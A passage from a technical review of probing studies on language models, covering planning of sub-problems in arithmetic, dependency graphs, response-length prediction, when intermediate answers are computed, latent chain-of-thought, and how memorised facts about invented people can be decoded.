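The method is less linear than Ye and colleagues' description, "nearly linear", suggests, because the changed embeddings pass through 12 non-linear layers before they reach the linear classifier. With GPT-2's standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the update would have about 408,000 trainable numbers, compared with 769 in an ordinary yes-no probe on these states. Many of those tokens never occur in the problems, but the probe still has much more freedom than a linear one. It also trained for 100,000 steps, as many as the model itself did on the easier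 set of problems. The comparison with a randomly initialised model is therefore essential.

### What the probes found

The "needed" probe was 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations, the longest in the easier training set, and 94.7% accurate on problems with 23. The "depends on" probe was at least 99% accurate on both true and false cases in the easier set. Checking these cases separately is useful because always answering "false" would be 83% accurate for this property and 92% for "needed and computable next". Ye and colleagues report that probes for all six properties beat both such guessing and the same probes on a randomly initialised transformer, except on the longest problems, where the model's own solutions also became less reliable. They conclude that the model has identified every needed quantity before it begins its solution.

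Ye and colleagues were more surprised that the probe could decode dependencies even for quantities that the question didn't require. Its accuracy on these was still above 99% in the easier set. Since the training solutions never compute unneeded quantities, they argue that the model had learned a skill beyond what its training data required. However, when the question comes last, the model processes the rules without information about which quantities will matter, so working out extra dependencies could be useful preparation. They also trained models on problems that began with the question, which removes this reason for working out extra dependencies. The probe still correctly identified at least 97.8% of the true dependencies of unneeded quantities.

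They then compared probe accuracy in a 20-layer model for needed quantities at different numbers of steps from the question. Probes on early layers were accurate mainly for quantities close to the question, while probes on later layers were also accurate for more distant ones. This suggests that the model traces the graph backwards from the question as it goes through its layers, which would also explain why depth mattered for performance. A 20-layer model with 576 numbers per hidden state solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer model with 1,920 numbers per state and about twice as many weights solved 27.3%.

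### Predicting mistakes

If the probe detects which sub-problems the model has singled out, its mistakes should match the model's. The model made few unnecessary computations on ordinary problems, so Ye and colleagues kept each problem's rules but changed which quantity the question asked for. With these unfamiliar combinations of rules and question, the model began to include some unneeded steps.

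On the 15-operation problems altered in this way, the "needed" probe was 93.4% accurate over all quantities. The model's correct solutions included 332 unneeded quantities. Before the model began writing its solutions, the probe had classified only 105 of these (31.6%) as unneeded and the other 227 as needed. On the harder 21-operation problems, it correctly classified only 262 of 1,280 such quantities (20.5%).

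The link was weaker for incorrect solutions. Ye and colleagues took the first incorrect quantity in each of these and checked the cases in which it wasn't ready to compute. For problems with 20 operations, the "computable next" probe correctly classified 172 of 227 such quantities as not ready (75.8%, against 99.3% over all quantities). The "needed and computable next" probe was right in 119 of 228 cases (52.2%, against 99.2%). They attribute wrong answers mainly to errors in these two internal predictions, but errors in the "computable next" prediction would explain only about a quarter of the cases in which the model tried to compute a quantity too early.

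Even so, the shared mistakes are some of the best evidence in the study. If the probe solved the problems by itself, we would have no particular reason to expect it to fail where the model does. But the mistakes may also overlap because some quantities are hard for any solver. To check this, one could probe a second model, trained from a different random start, and measure how often its probe fails on the first model's mistakes.

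### Stored in advance or worked out on request?

The main weakness of V-probing is that it adds text to the input. The frozen model processes the appended description with all its layers, and the description's tokens can attend to the whole problem. The model may have stored the set of needed quantities by the end of the question, or it may not determine whether a quantity, such as the number of daypacks, is needed until it processes the description.

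The random-model baseline can't separate these possibilities, because a random model can't do either. It shows that the probe relies on trained weights, but not when the model computes what the probe detects. The shared mistakes and the pattern across layers also leave both possibilities open. The same weights could produce the same mistake at either time, and the model could produce the layer pattern by tracing the graph backwards at the appended tokens.

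The model's behaviour shows that some selection happens early. Each solution sentence starts by naming a quantity, so the model has to find one that is both needed and computable before it writes the first name. This is evidence that the model has selected only one quantity, while the claim is about the full list of needed quantities.

A more direct test would train ordinary linear probes on the last token of the question, with no description appended, to predict whether the answer requires the quantity defined in the first rule, the second rule, and so on. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used probes without added descriptions in a simpler setting, a transformer trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The records didn't label the subgoals, but linear probes could partly decode them, with accuracy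 rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

### Dependency graphs in pretrained models

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for similar structure in models not trained specially for the task. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a graph of one-way arrows with no loops, like the one in the backpack problem. They mainly used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and ProofWriter, a collection of small logic puzzles with known proofs. For each statement in a proof, linear probes predicted its depth (how far along the proof it comes), its distance from other statements, and whether an arrow joins it directly to another.

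Their first experiment also appended text, giving the model the puzzle followed by one statement from the proof. They averaged the hidden states over that statement and, unlike Ye and colleagues, did not change the embeddings. The probes did best in the middle layers and clearly beat a word-count baseline, probes given the statement without the puzzle, and probes trained on shuffled labels. These comparisons show that the probes' performance depends on the puzzle, but the model may have worked out the statement's place in the proof only once the statement was appended.

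The three properties also overlap. In the test data, 90% of pairs one level apart had a direct arrow, compared with 11% of pairs two levels apart. Predicting an arrow whenever two depths differed by one would find 82% of the arrows. A probe's success at predicting arrows therefore adds little evidence beyond its success at predicting depth.

The second experiment avoided the appended text by reading hidden states where the model mentioned a statement in its own reasoning. The proof graph became easier to reconstruct as the model wrote. Runs that ended in correct and incorrect answers started out alike, but only the correct ones showed a sustained improvement. This design removes the problem of computing on request, but the written reasoning now supplies information that the probe could use. Proofs usually move from premises to conclusions, so a probe might infer depth partly from how late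 a statement appears. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only position would help to rule this out.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the true graph. They did this for 121 puzzles the model had originally got wrong, with three runs each. After 384 tokens of reasoning, continuations without intervention were correct in 47 of 363 runs. One intervention raised this to 63, and three raised it to 73. The interventions hardly affected puzzles the model had originally solved. The graph information therefore seems to influence the answer, although most failures remained. The method requires the correct proof in advance, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model information about the solution.

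### Knowing how much work lies ahead

A model's hidden states could also encode a rough estimate of the work ahead without encoding a list of steps. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small non-linear probes that predicted, from the hidden states of prompts, how many reasoning steps the response would contain. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on models that write long chains of thought. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning in tokens from the hidden state just before it began, with a correlation above 0.8.

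Sheng and colleagues also computed difference-in-means directions between easy and hard mathematics questions. Steering along the average of these directions lengthened or shortened the chain of thought but did not change the length of the final answer. The direction therefore affects how long the model reasons. However, harder questions need longer solutions, and the wording of a question often indicates how hard it is.

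Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much a prompt's wording contributes to predicting response length. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, always guessing the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's responses gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A linear probe at the end of the prompt reduced this to 42.3. A predictor that used only prompt length and word counts reduced it to 50.5, half of the probe's improvement.

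The structure of a task can provide a similar shortcut. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) could predict reasoning length well from early hidden states on Parity, a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. But the model counts through the digits one by one, so a longer input means longer reasoning. Early hidden states predicted length poorly on a task about finding paths in a graph, where input length doesn't indicate reasoning length.

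Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the final answer to Parity from each stage of the written count, using non-linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task. The probability the probes assigned to the right answer stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose to 97%. This is consistent with the arithmetic results, because a model can identify which steps it needs without having carried them out, and in Parity the answer can change with every digit.

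*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many steps models can plan without writing any down, using tasks that involved finding paths in graphs. Small transformers trained from scratch discovered strategies with up to three hidden steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples. The trained and fine-tuned models saw only final answers during training. The arithmetic models of Ye and colleagues had an easier task to learn, because their training solutions showed which quantities to compute.

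### Does the model use what it has planned?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a navigation task with four possible moves. After the model had reasoned, a two-layer probe predicted its next move with 66.49% accuracy. The best accuracy for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Larger probes weren't consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probes were solving the navigation task themselves. The model may still not use this information when it chooses its later moves.

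Rhyming couplets are a convenient test case because the first line limits how the second can end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. The probes worked on the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based on word frequency.

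They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the completions to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. Those two models were still taking the rhyme from that word. The information at the line break may have been there only because attention had copied it from that word.

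Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, counting a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, Qwen3 models that planned the word "accountant" wrote "an" before it rather than "a". Planning ability increased with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

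## Can a probe tell when an intermediate answer has been computed?

A model can identify the sub-problems it needs to solve without having solved any of them. To find out when it computes a sub-answer, researchers can probe for the value at every token, from the start of the question to the end of the chain of thought, and see where a probe first succeeds. One research group ran nearly the same experiment of this kind twice and reached opposite conclusions. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024; revised April 2025) concluded that models solve simple sub-problems before they start writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2026) concluded that models compute sub-answers only while they write. The main change to the probing was how the group split the examples between training and testing.

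### The experiment

A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". The prompt contains three solved examples that show the model how to lay out its chain of thought. Here, the model should copy both equations, state that B=5, return to the equation for A, substitute 5 for B and finish with A=6.

Every number and every variable's value is a single digit. The digits, variable names and signs (plus or minus) vary between problems, but all problems at a given difficulty level have the same form, so each position always plays the same role. Kudo and colleagues could therefore train a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable. Each probe predicts a digit from 0 to 9, and is trained on 10,000 hidden states and tested on another 2,000.

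They counted a variable v as computed from the first token at which the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate:

t*(v) = min { t : max over layers of accuracy(t, layer, v) > 0.90 }

Under this rule, the model found the value in advance if that token comes before the chain of thought. Nearly all the models solved these problems almost perfectly, so wrong answers don't complicate the analysis.

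### Same question, opposite answers

These are the best accuracies at any token and layer before the chain of thought, for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Variable | Steps to compute it | 2025 version (%) | 2026 version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in "A=1+B, B=2" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B in "A=1+B, B=2+3" | 1 | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| A in the same problem | 2 | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| B when the problem adds an unneeded "C=4+5" | 1 | 99.2 | 47.7 |
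| C in the same problem | 1 | 99.1 | 43.7 |

In the 2025 version, eight of the nine models passed the 90% threshold for B before writing anything, and the ninth, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 86.5%. In the 2026 version, none passed it, and the highest score was 67.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B.

The 2026 version split the data so that no arithmetic expression, such as "2+3", appeared in both the training and test problems. The 2025 version made sure only that no complete problem appeared twice, so a probe could be trained on "2+3" and then tested on it with different variable names. Kudo and colleagues explain that the new split stops probes from memorising answers, but they don't appear to mention that they reached the opposite conclusion in the earlier version.

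With the new split, each value needed for the answer first passed the threshold in the equation where the chain states it (B at "B=5" and A at "A=6"). A high score there is almost inevitable, because the model chooses "5" as the next token after "B=" using a linear function of its final hidden state. After the model writes the digit, a probe can also read it from the text. The 100% accuracy for B during the chain therefore adds little to what we already know from the model's correct answer. The disagreement is about the earlier tokens, between the end of "B=2+3" in the question and "B=" in the chain.

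### A table of 110 sums

One possible explanation is that the 2025 probes memorised the answers. When all numbers and results are single digits, there are only 110 possible expressions, 11 for each value. For example, 5 comes from six sums (0+5 to 5+0) and five differences (5−0 to 9−4). Each expression would appear about 90 times on average in 10,000 training problems, so almost every expression in the test set would also have appeared in training.

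Because hidden states have thousands of coordinates, a linear probe could learn to assign any digit to any of the 110 expressions, provided the states differ from one expression to the next by more than separate contributions from each digit. Such differences are likely, since transformer layers mix their inputs non-linearly. The probe could then learn that "2+3" goes with 8 as easily as it could learn that it goes with 5. The model would need to have combined the two digits and the sign in one state, but it wouldn't need to have worked out the result.

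Memorising would also explain the pattern that led Kudo and colleagues to their conclusion. Probe accuracy before the chain was high for values one step away and much lower for values that took more steps, as it would be if the model solved only single steps in advance. But each extra step also multiplies the number of possible expressions by 11, so each expression appears less often in training, and a probe that learns a table would become less accurate too. In their hardest problems, of the form "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2", there are 110 ways to make C, 1,210 to make B and 13,310 to make A. The average expression would appear in training about 90 times for C, about 8 times for B and less than once for A. The probes' accuracies were 99.8% for C, 49.0% for B and 25.1% for A.

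A linear probe can also add two digits that a state stores separately, but this does not explain the 2025 scores well, because a probe that had learned to add would do well on new expressions too. The same argument counts against the simplest form of the 2025 conclusion, that the state holds 5 in the same form however the model reached it. If it did, a probe trained on 1+4 and 8−3 should have recognised 5 after 2+3.

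The 2025 version includes one check on what the probes could do by themselves. Kudo and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch, one only on problems in which C was unneeded and the other on random mixtures of up to three equations. Both solved the test problems almost perfectly. Probes for C reached at most 21.5% on the specialised model and 98.2% on the general one. A probe therefore can't retrieve a sum from just any model that has processed the two digits. However, a memorising probe would succeed whether the general model had added 4 and 5 or only combined them in one state.

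A control task could directly measure how much the probes memorise. The researchers would give each of the 110 expressions a random digit as its label and train the same probes with the 2025 split. If those probes scored close to 99%, the original 99.7% would be no evidence that the model had done any addition.

### Could the stricter test miss a real sum?

The hidden state may still contain the sum despite the drop to 50.5%. Suppose the state after "2+3" has a large component specific to that expression and a smaller one common to all expressions that equal 5. Both components predict the label on the training examples, so the probe may rely on the larger one, which doesn't help with new expressions. The model could also represent 5 along somewhat different directions depending on whether it comes from addition or subtraction. In either case, the later, non-linear layers might still be able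 to use the sum.

Some information about the sum seems to carry over to new expressions. In the 2026 version, five of the nine models have exactly the same accuracy for A before the chain, 17.8%, presumably because their probes do no better than choosing the most common digit. The scores for B range from 28.9% on Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% on Qwen2.5-32B, which is too wide for guessing to explain. The larger model may represent the sum more clearly, or it may just store the two digits in a way that makes them easier for the probe to add. Splitting the data by expression can't distinguish these explanations.

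The 90% threshold hides this partial success, because 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A both count as "not computed". The threshold was less of a problem in the 2025 version, where most scores for B were close to 100%. Taking the maximum over tokens and layers also biases the scores upwards, since it selects the best of several hundred probes using the test set. With 2,000 test examples, this would add a few points at most, so it can't account for the difference between the versions.

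Memorising is the better explanation for most of the difference, because it predicts both the drop on new expressions and the decline with more steps. It is harder to establish that the model has not yet found B when it finishes reading the question, because the evidence is a probe's failure. A better experiment would use larger numbers. With operands and results from 0 to 99, there would be 10,100 expressions, 101 for each value. Researchers could then train a probe on dozens of expressions for each value and test it on others, which would make memorising much less effective.

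### The variable nobody asked about

Kudo and colleagues also reversed their interpretation of the unneeded variable C. In 2025, they could decode its value before the chain with 99.1% accuracy, and they inferred that models compute everything by brute force and ignore what they don't need. In 2026, the accuracy was 43.7%, and they suggested that the model may have an efficient way to avoid unnecessary calculations.

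The comparison with B gives little support to the newer suggestion. B and C each take one step, but only B is needed. In both versions, the probes found hardly any difference between them before the model began to write. B's accuracy was 47.7%, only four points higher than C's, and in 2025 the two were at 99.2% and 99.1%. A large difference appears only during the chain, where B reaches 100% and C stays at 23.7%. But the chain states B's value and never mentions C, so the text itself could produce this difference. Probes for whether a quantity is needed, as in the school arithmetic problems of Ye and colleagues, are a more direct way to study selection.

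Probes for values can still help locate errors. When Llama-3.2-3B got a problem wrong, Kudo and colleagues found that a probe could often decode the correct value at an earlier step. Such an error would be a failure to keep or use a sub-answer, but the probe could predict the right value even when the model's own value is wrong.

### Patching the question and patching the chain

Both versions also used activation patching, and here their results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. In the 2025 version, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B on "A=1+B, B=2+4, A=?", whose answer is 7. They then replaced some of its hidden states with states from the same problem with "B=2+3", whose answer is 6. They did this for 2,000 test problems, in layer 12 and above:

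| States replaced | Chain of thought | Answers that switched to the donor problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens where B was decodable | The model writes its own | 100% |
| Three later tokens in the question | The model writes its own | 0% |
| Two tokens where B was decodable | Researchers force the original chain | 0% |

Kudo and colleagues concluded from these results that the model uses its early value of B only to write the chain, and then takes the final answer from the chain.

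The switch in every answer does not establish that the model had computed B, because the two problems differ in a digit as well as in a sum. The patched-in states may have carried only the last digit, 3, and not the total, 5. The model would then write "B=2+3", work out 5 in the chain and arrive at 6. Patching the states from "B=1+4" into "B=2+4" could separate these explanations, because the last digit is the same in both. If the model still copied "2+4" into its chain but followed it with "B=5", this would suggest that the patch had transferred a sum.

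In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues patched the hidden states of one equation at a time, across four layers, and checked the final answer once the chain was in place. Patching the question had little effect, but patching the later part of the chain could change the answer. Each step of the chain also depended mainly on the step before it. In both this experiment and the 2025 one, where no answers changed when they forced the model to keep its original chain, the model takes its final answer from what it has written.

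That finding helps show whether the written reasoning matters, but it doesn't settle when the model first computes B. A model could work out B while reading the question, work it out again during the chain, and use only the later result. The format makes this hard to detect because the chain always includes B before the answer requires it.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models reason without writing the steps down, so their intermediate values can't be read from the text. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied one method for training such models, CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation). CODI trains a single model to answer in two modes, either after writing an ordinary chain of thought or after producing a short series of vectors (six in the main experiments). Training moves the hidden states just before the answer in the vector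 mode closer to those in the written mode.

The task is a running calculation modulo 50. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and updates a state s:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the intermediate state s₂ is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 6 + 1 = 79, which is 29 modulo 50. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer on this task and looked for s₂ in the six vectors.

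Linear probes decoded s₂ from all six vectors with a confidence close to 1. A second method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to its earlier hidden states. It gave the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the vector. Its agreement with the probes is valuable because the logit lens has no weights to train, so it can't memorise a table of results.

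Interventions showed that the model used some of these vectors more than others. Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong x₂ and then restored individual hidden states from a correct run. Restoring the state at the marker that opens the vectors, after the second layer, brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first vector recovered around 80%, and the second around 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later vectors recovered nothing, although a probe could still read s₂ there. In another test, they blocked the answer's access to all but one of these positions, and any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The two tests differ on where the useful information stops, but both show that s₂ can be decoded at positions the answer doesn't depend on.

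Probes couldn't decode the last input, x₃, from the six vectors but could decode it at the answer position, where some heads attended directly to it. The model apparently computes s₂ in the vectors and combines it with x₃ only at the end.

With three updates, both intermediate states were decodable. With four or more updates, usually only the last intermediate state was decodable, though sometimes the last two were. This was still true with 31 updates, and giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't reliably produce more steps.

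The arithmetic may explain this. Multiplying by an input that shares a factor with 50 discards information. For example, multiplying any number by 10 and adding 1 leaves five possible results modulo 50: 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. About 59% of the inputs from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50, so early inputs often have little influence on the final answer. The model can do well with a rough summary of the early inputs if it handles the last few more carefully.

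A prime modulus such as 41 removes this shortcut, because multiplying by a non-zero number never merges two states. Liang and Pan found that accuracy then dropped sharply and even the last intermediate state could no longer be decoded from the vectors. They saw the same contrast in a task built from arbitrary lookup tables, where they could choose how many of the tables merged states.

These results give two reasons why a probe might find no intermediate answer. The model may not need the early states when the modulus is 50, but it does when the modulus is prime, and the drop in accuracy there suggests that it has failed to compute them. The probe's score alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, so the accuracy of the model's answers matters as much as the probe's.

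### States that recover the right answer

Ordinary questions rarely come with a list of correct intermediate values. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids the need for one by labelling each hidden state according to what it does when patched:

1. Ask the model a question, let it write a chain of thought, and save the hidden state of every token in the chain at a late layer.
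2. Ask the question again, this time telling the model to give only the answer.
3. Just before it answers, replace its last hidden state with one from the chain.
4. Label the saved state "recovering" if the model now answers correctly and "failed" if it doesn't.

The study covers 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes predicted which states did so on questions the probes hadn't seen, with average AUROCs of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The earlier comparison with shuffled labels showed that a state's position in the chain explains only part of this performance.

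A recovering state may occur before the model has found the answer, because the patched model can generate up to 400 tokens and may do the remaining work after the patch. For example, the state might prompt the model to write out a calculation. Llama answered only 0.4% of the multi-step arithmetic questions correctly when told to give just the answer, yet the probe for recovering states on that task reached an AUROC of 0.88.

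Luck also affects the labels. When a true-or-false statement is true, any patch that makes the model answer "True" counts as a success. In Qwen, 46% of patches succeeded on tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on other tasks. The probes were weaker on the two-answer tasks, and on one that asks about causes, the AUROC was 0.52, practically chance.

The probes also transferred between tasks. In both models, a probe trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, although the average AUROC for tasks of different types was only 0.65 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. A probe that recognised particular answers should not transfer from film recommendations to logic puzzles. The probes may be detecting something more general, such as whether the model is about to commit to an answer or continue its explanation.

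The researchers then used the labels to improve the model's direct answers. For each question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and computed a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, without changing its length. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Ordinary chains of thought reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens. Rotating the hidden state to point along the average of the failed states instead reduced accuracy to 9% in Llama and 16% in Qwen.

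The comparison with chains of thought is unequal because the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states were recovering. They could choose from an average of about 185 states per question in Llama and 238 in Qwen, and they tested each direction on the same question that had produced it. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than without intervention. A model they trained to predict the direction from the prompt didn't help either.

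These experiments show that most questions have a hidden state that leads to the right answer, but they don't provide a way to find it without an answer key. The probe might provide one. To test this, the researchers could use it to score every state in the chain for each new question, patch in the highest-scoring state, and measure how often the model answers correctly.

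## Can a probe find a fact the model has memorised?

An arithmetic problem contains the information needed to solve it, but the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" doesn't contain the word "trumpet", so a model that continues it correctly must have learned the fact in training. The natural place to look for the fact is the hidden state at the name, but a probe can fail to find it there even when the model has learned it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models that predicted the details of biographies almost perfectly, although probes could find few of those details from the people's names.

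### From weights to hidden states

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay the same for every prompt. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a text, so a probe can read a fact only after the model has used its weights to put that fact into a hidden state.

The MLP steps seem to do much of this work. Leaving out constants, the output of a standard MLP is

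MLP(h) = f(k₁·h)v₁ + f(k₂·h)v₂ + …

where the k's and v's are vectors in the weights and f is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Each k responds to some pattern in the state, and when the pattern occurs, the MLP adds the corresponding v. If one k matches the state at "Davis" after "Miles", its v can add information about trumpets. Real models probably spread a fact over many such pairs.

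*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how successive layers add information about a person to the hidden state at their name. About halfway through the network, that state contains what the model needs to answer a question about the person, and attention heads in later layers pick out the relevant attribute. But the architecture doesn't force a model to attach a fact to a name, and the weights may produce the fact only in response to other words.

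### A hundred thousand invented people

A model trained on internet text may answer a question about a person correctly because the same question was in its training data. To rule this out, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people. They gave each one a unique name and chose a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The employer determines the sixth attribute, the city where the person works. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

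Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. In the simplest dataset, every person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 12-layer model with 124 million weights on only these biographies, for about 540 passes. Given the preceding text, the trained model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time.

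They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and asked it the same six questions about the other half:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, with different wording in the standard order | 41 |
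| Five, with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6 |

After full fine-tuning, the model trained on one biography per person answered questions about the people it was fine-tuned on with near-perfect accuracy, so it had learned how to answer questions. But its accuracy on held-out people averaged 9.7% across six attributes. Most of that came from birth dates, which directly follow the name and which it got right 33% of the time. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed on held-out people.

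### P-probing: reading along the biography

To find where the facts appear, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and took the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. At every position, they trained linear classifiers for all six attributes. They call this P-probing, where P stands for "position". As in the arithmetic study's V-probing, they also trained a small change to the input embeddings, here of rank 2.

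The table gives accuracy on the first token of four attributes. "Early" means the second of the six positions, which comes just before the birth city in the standard order:

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common token (%) | One biography, early (%) | One biography, just before the attribute (%) | Five varied and shuffled biographies, early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 37.0 | 37.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
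| Major | 4.0 | 4.6 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Employer | 1.5 | 1.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| City of work | 14.8 | 15.4 | 100 | 99.8 |

As in the arithmetic chains, the high scores just before the attribute mainly reflect the model's next-token prediction, so the early scores are more informative. With one biography per person, the probes did no better than guessing even after the model had read the name and the birth date. With five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes were at least 99.8% accurate even at the first position, before any attribute had appeared.

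The model doesn't need the name because the rest of the biography identifies the person. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so these two attributes alone identify about 99% of them. The model has already seen both when it has to predict an employer, so it can rely on an association such as "born on this date in this city, therefore works for Meta". Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", but it predicts the training text well and fails only when a question gives just the name.

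This strategy is less useful when the model sees a person's attributes in several different orders, because any attribute may come straight after the name. Shuffling a single biography doesn't help, since each person's attributes still appear in only one order. Allen-Zhu and Li also built a dataset in which the employer always came before the city of work, while the order of other parts of the biography varied. The probes predicted the city much more accurately once the employer had appeared, so the model had linked the city partly to the employer.

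### Q-probing: reading from the name alone

P-probing gives the model part of a biography, while Q-probing (Q for "query") gives it only a full name between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier then predicts each attribute from the last layer's state at the end marker. As in P-probing, the embeddings are also given a small low-rank change, here of rank 16.

The end marker gives the model an extra token at which to compute. This made V-probing hard to interpret, but it matters less here because the attributes are random, so the name contains no information about them. If a probe succeeds on people it wasn't trained on, the facts must come from the model's weights, whichever token the model retrieves them at.

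Across the datasets, Q-probing accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers. Both were low with one biography per person and high with five varied and shuffled ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions about a person only if pretraining has linked the facts to the person's name. P-probes that could also make small changes to the model's attention weights did not do significantly better, so the probe's simplicity doesn't seem to explain the low accuracy.

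A model may therefore have memorised a fact even if a probe at the name fails to find it. The one-biography model could presumably still produce Anya's employer by generating her biography from the beginning, because each sentence would help it predict the next. To test for memorisation, a researcher should also give the model the original text up to the fact and check whether it continues correctly.

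A probe's ability to decode a memorised fact about a person can depend on training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied and shuffled biographies, to a dataset in which everyone else had one shuffled biography. They fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were unchanged, and probes decoded their attributes more directly from the hidden states at their names. Adding Wikipedia and books to a similar dataset did not have this effect. Including questions about half of the people in the original training also helped, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with one biography each.

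### New people and common answers

A probe for facts needs different people in its training and test sets. Suppose Anya works at Meta and has five biographies, and a researcher puts four in the training set and one in the test set. From the four, the probe could learn to associate the hidden states after her name with Meta. It might then succeed on the fifth even if the model had never connected her with Meta. If all five are in the test set, the probe cannot learn her employer during its own training.

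With real people, even this split leaves a shortcut, because names often indicate gender, nationality and native language. A probe could learn that French-sounding names go with French birthplaces and apply the rule to people it hasn't seen. Running the same probe on the starting vectors of the name tokens helps to measure how much can be predicted from the name alone.

Common answers also inflate accuracy. In the one-biography model, the P-probe just after the name scored 38.0% for university and 5.9% for birth city. Always guessing the most common first token would score 37.0% and 2.5%, respectively. The probe therefore improved on guessing by 3.4 points for birth city but only 1.0 point for university, despite the much higher university score.

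*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a widely used collection of real facts. Asked which university people attended, OLMo-3-7B, an open model, began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A method that always predicted this token would agree with the model 59% of the time without distinguishing any two people. Scoring the complete answer avoids this. It would also help to run a control task in which the attributes are shuffled among the people, so that each answer stays as common as before, and see how well the same probe does.

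Rare answers cause the opposite problem. Almost every company has a different chief executive, so the name of a test-set company's chief executive probably never occurs in the training set. An ordinary classifier can't learn a class without examples, so probing such facts requires a method that can produce answers it wasn't trained on.

### Linear maps from subject to object

Hernandez and colleagues developed one. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. Let s be the hidden state at the end of the subject in some middle layer, and F(s) the final state from which the model predicts the object. F is non-linear, but near a known subject s₀ one can approximate it by

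F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of slopes that records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Averaging over eight example subjects gives one map for the whole relation:

predicted final state = βWs + b

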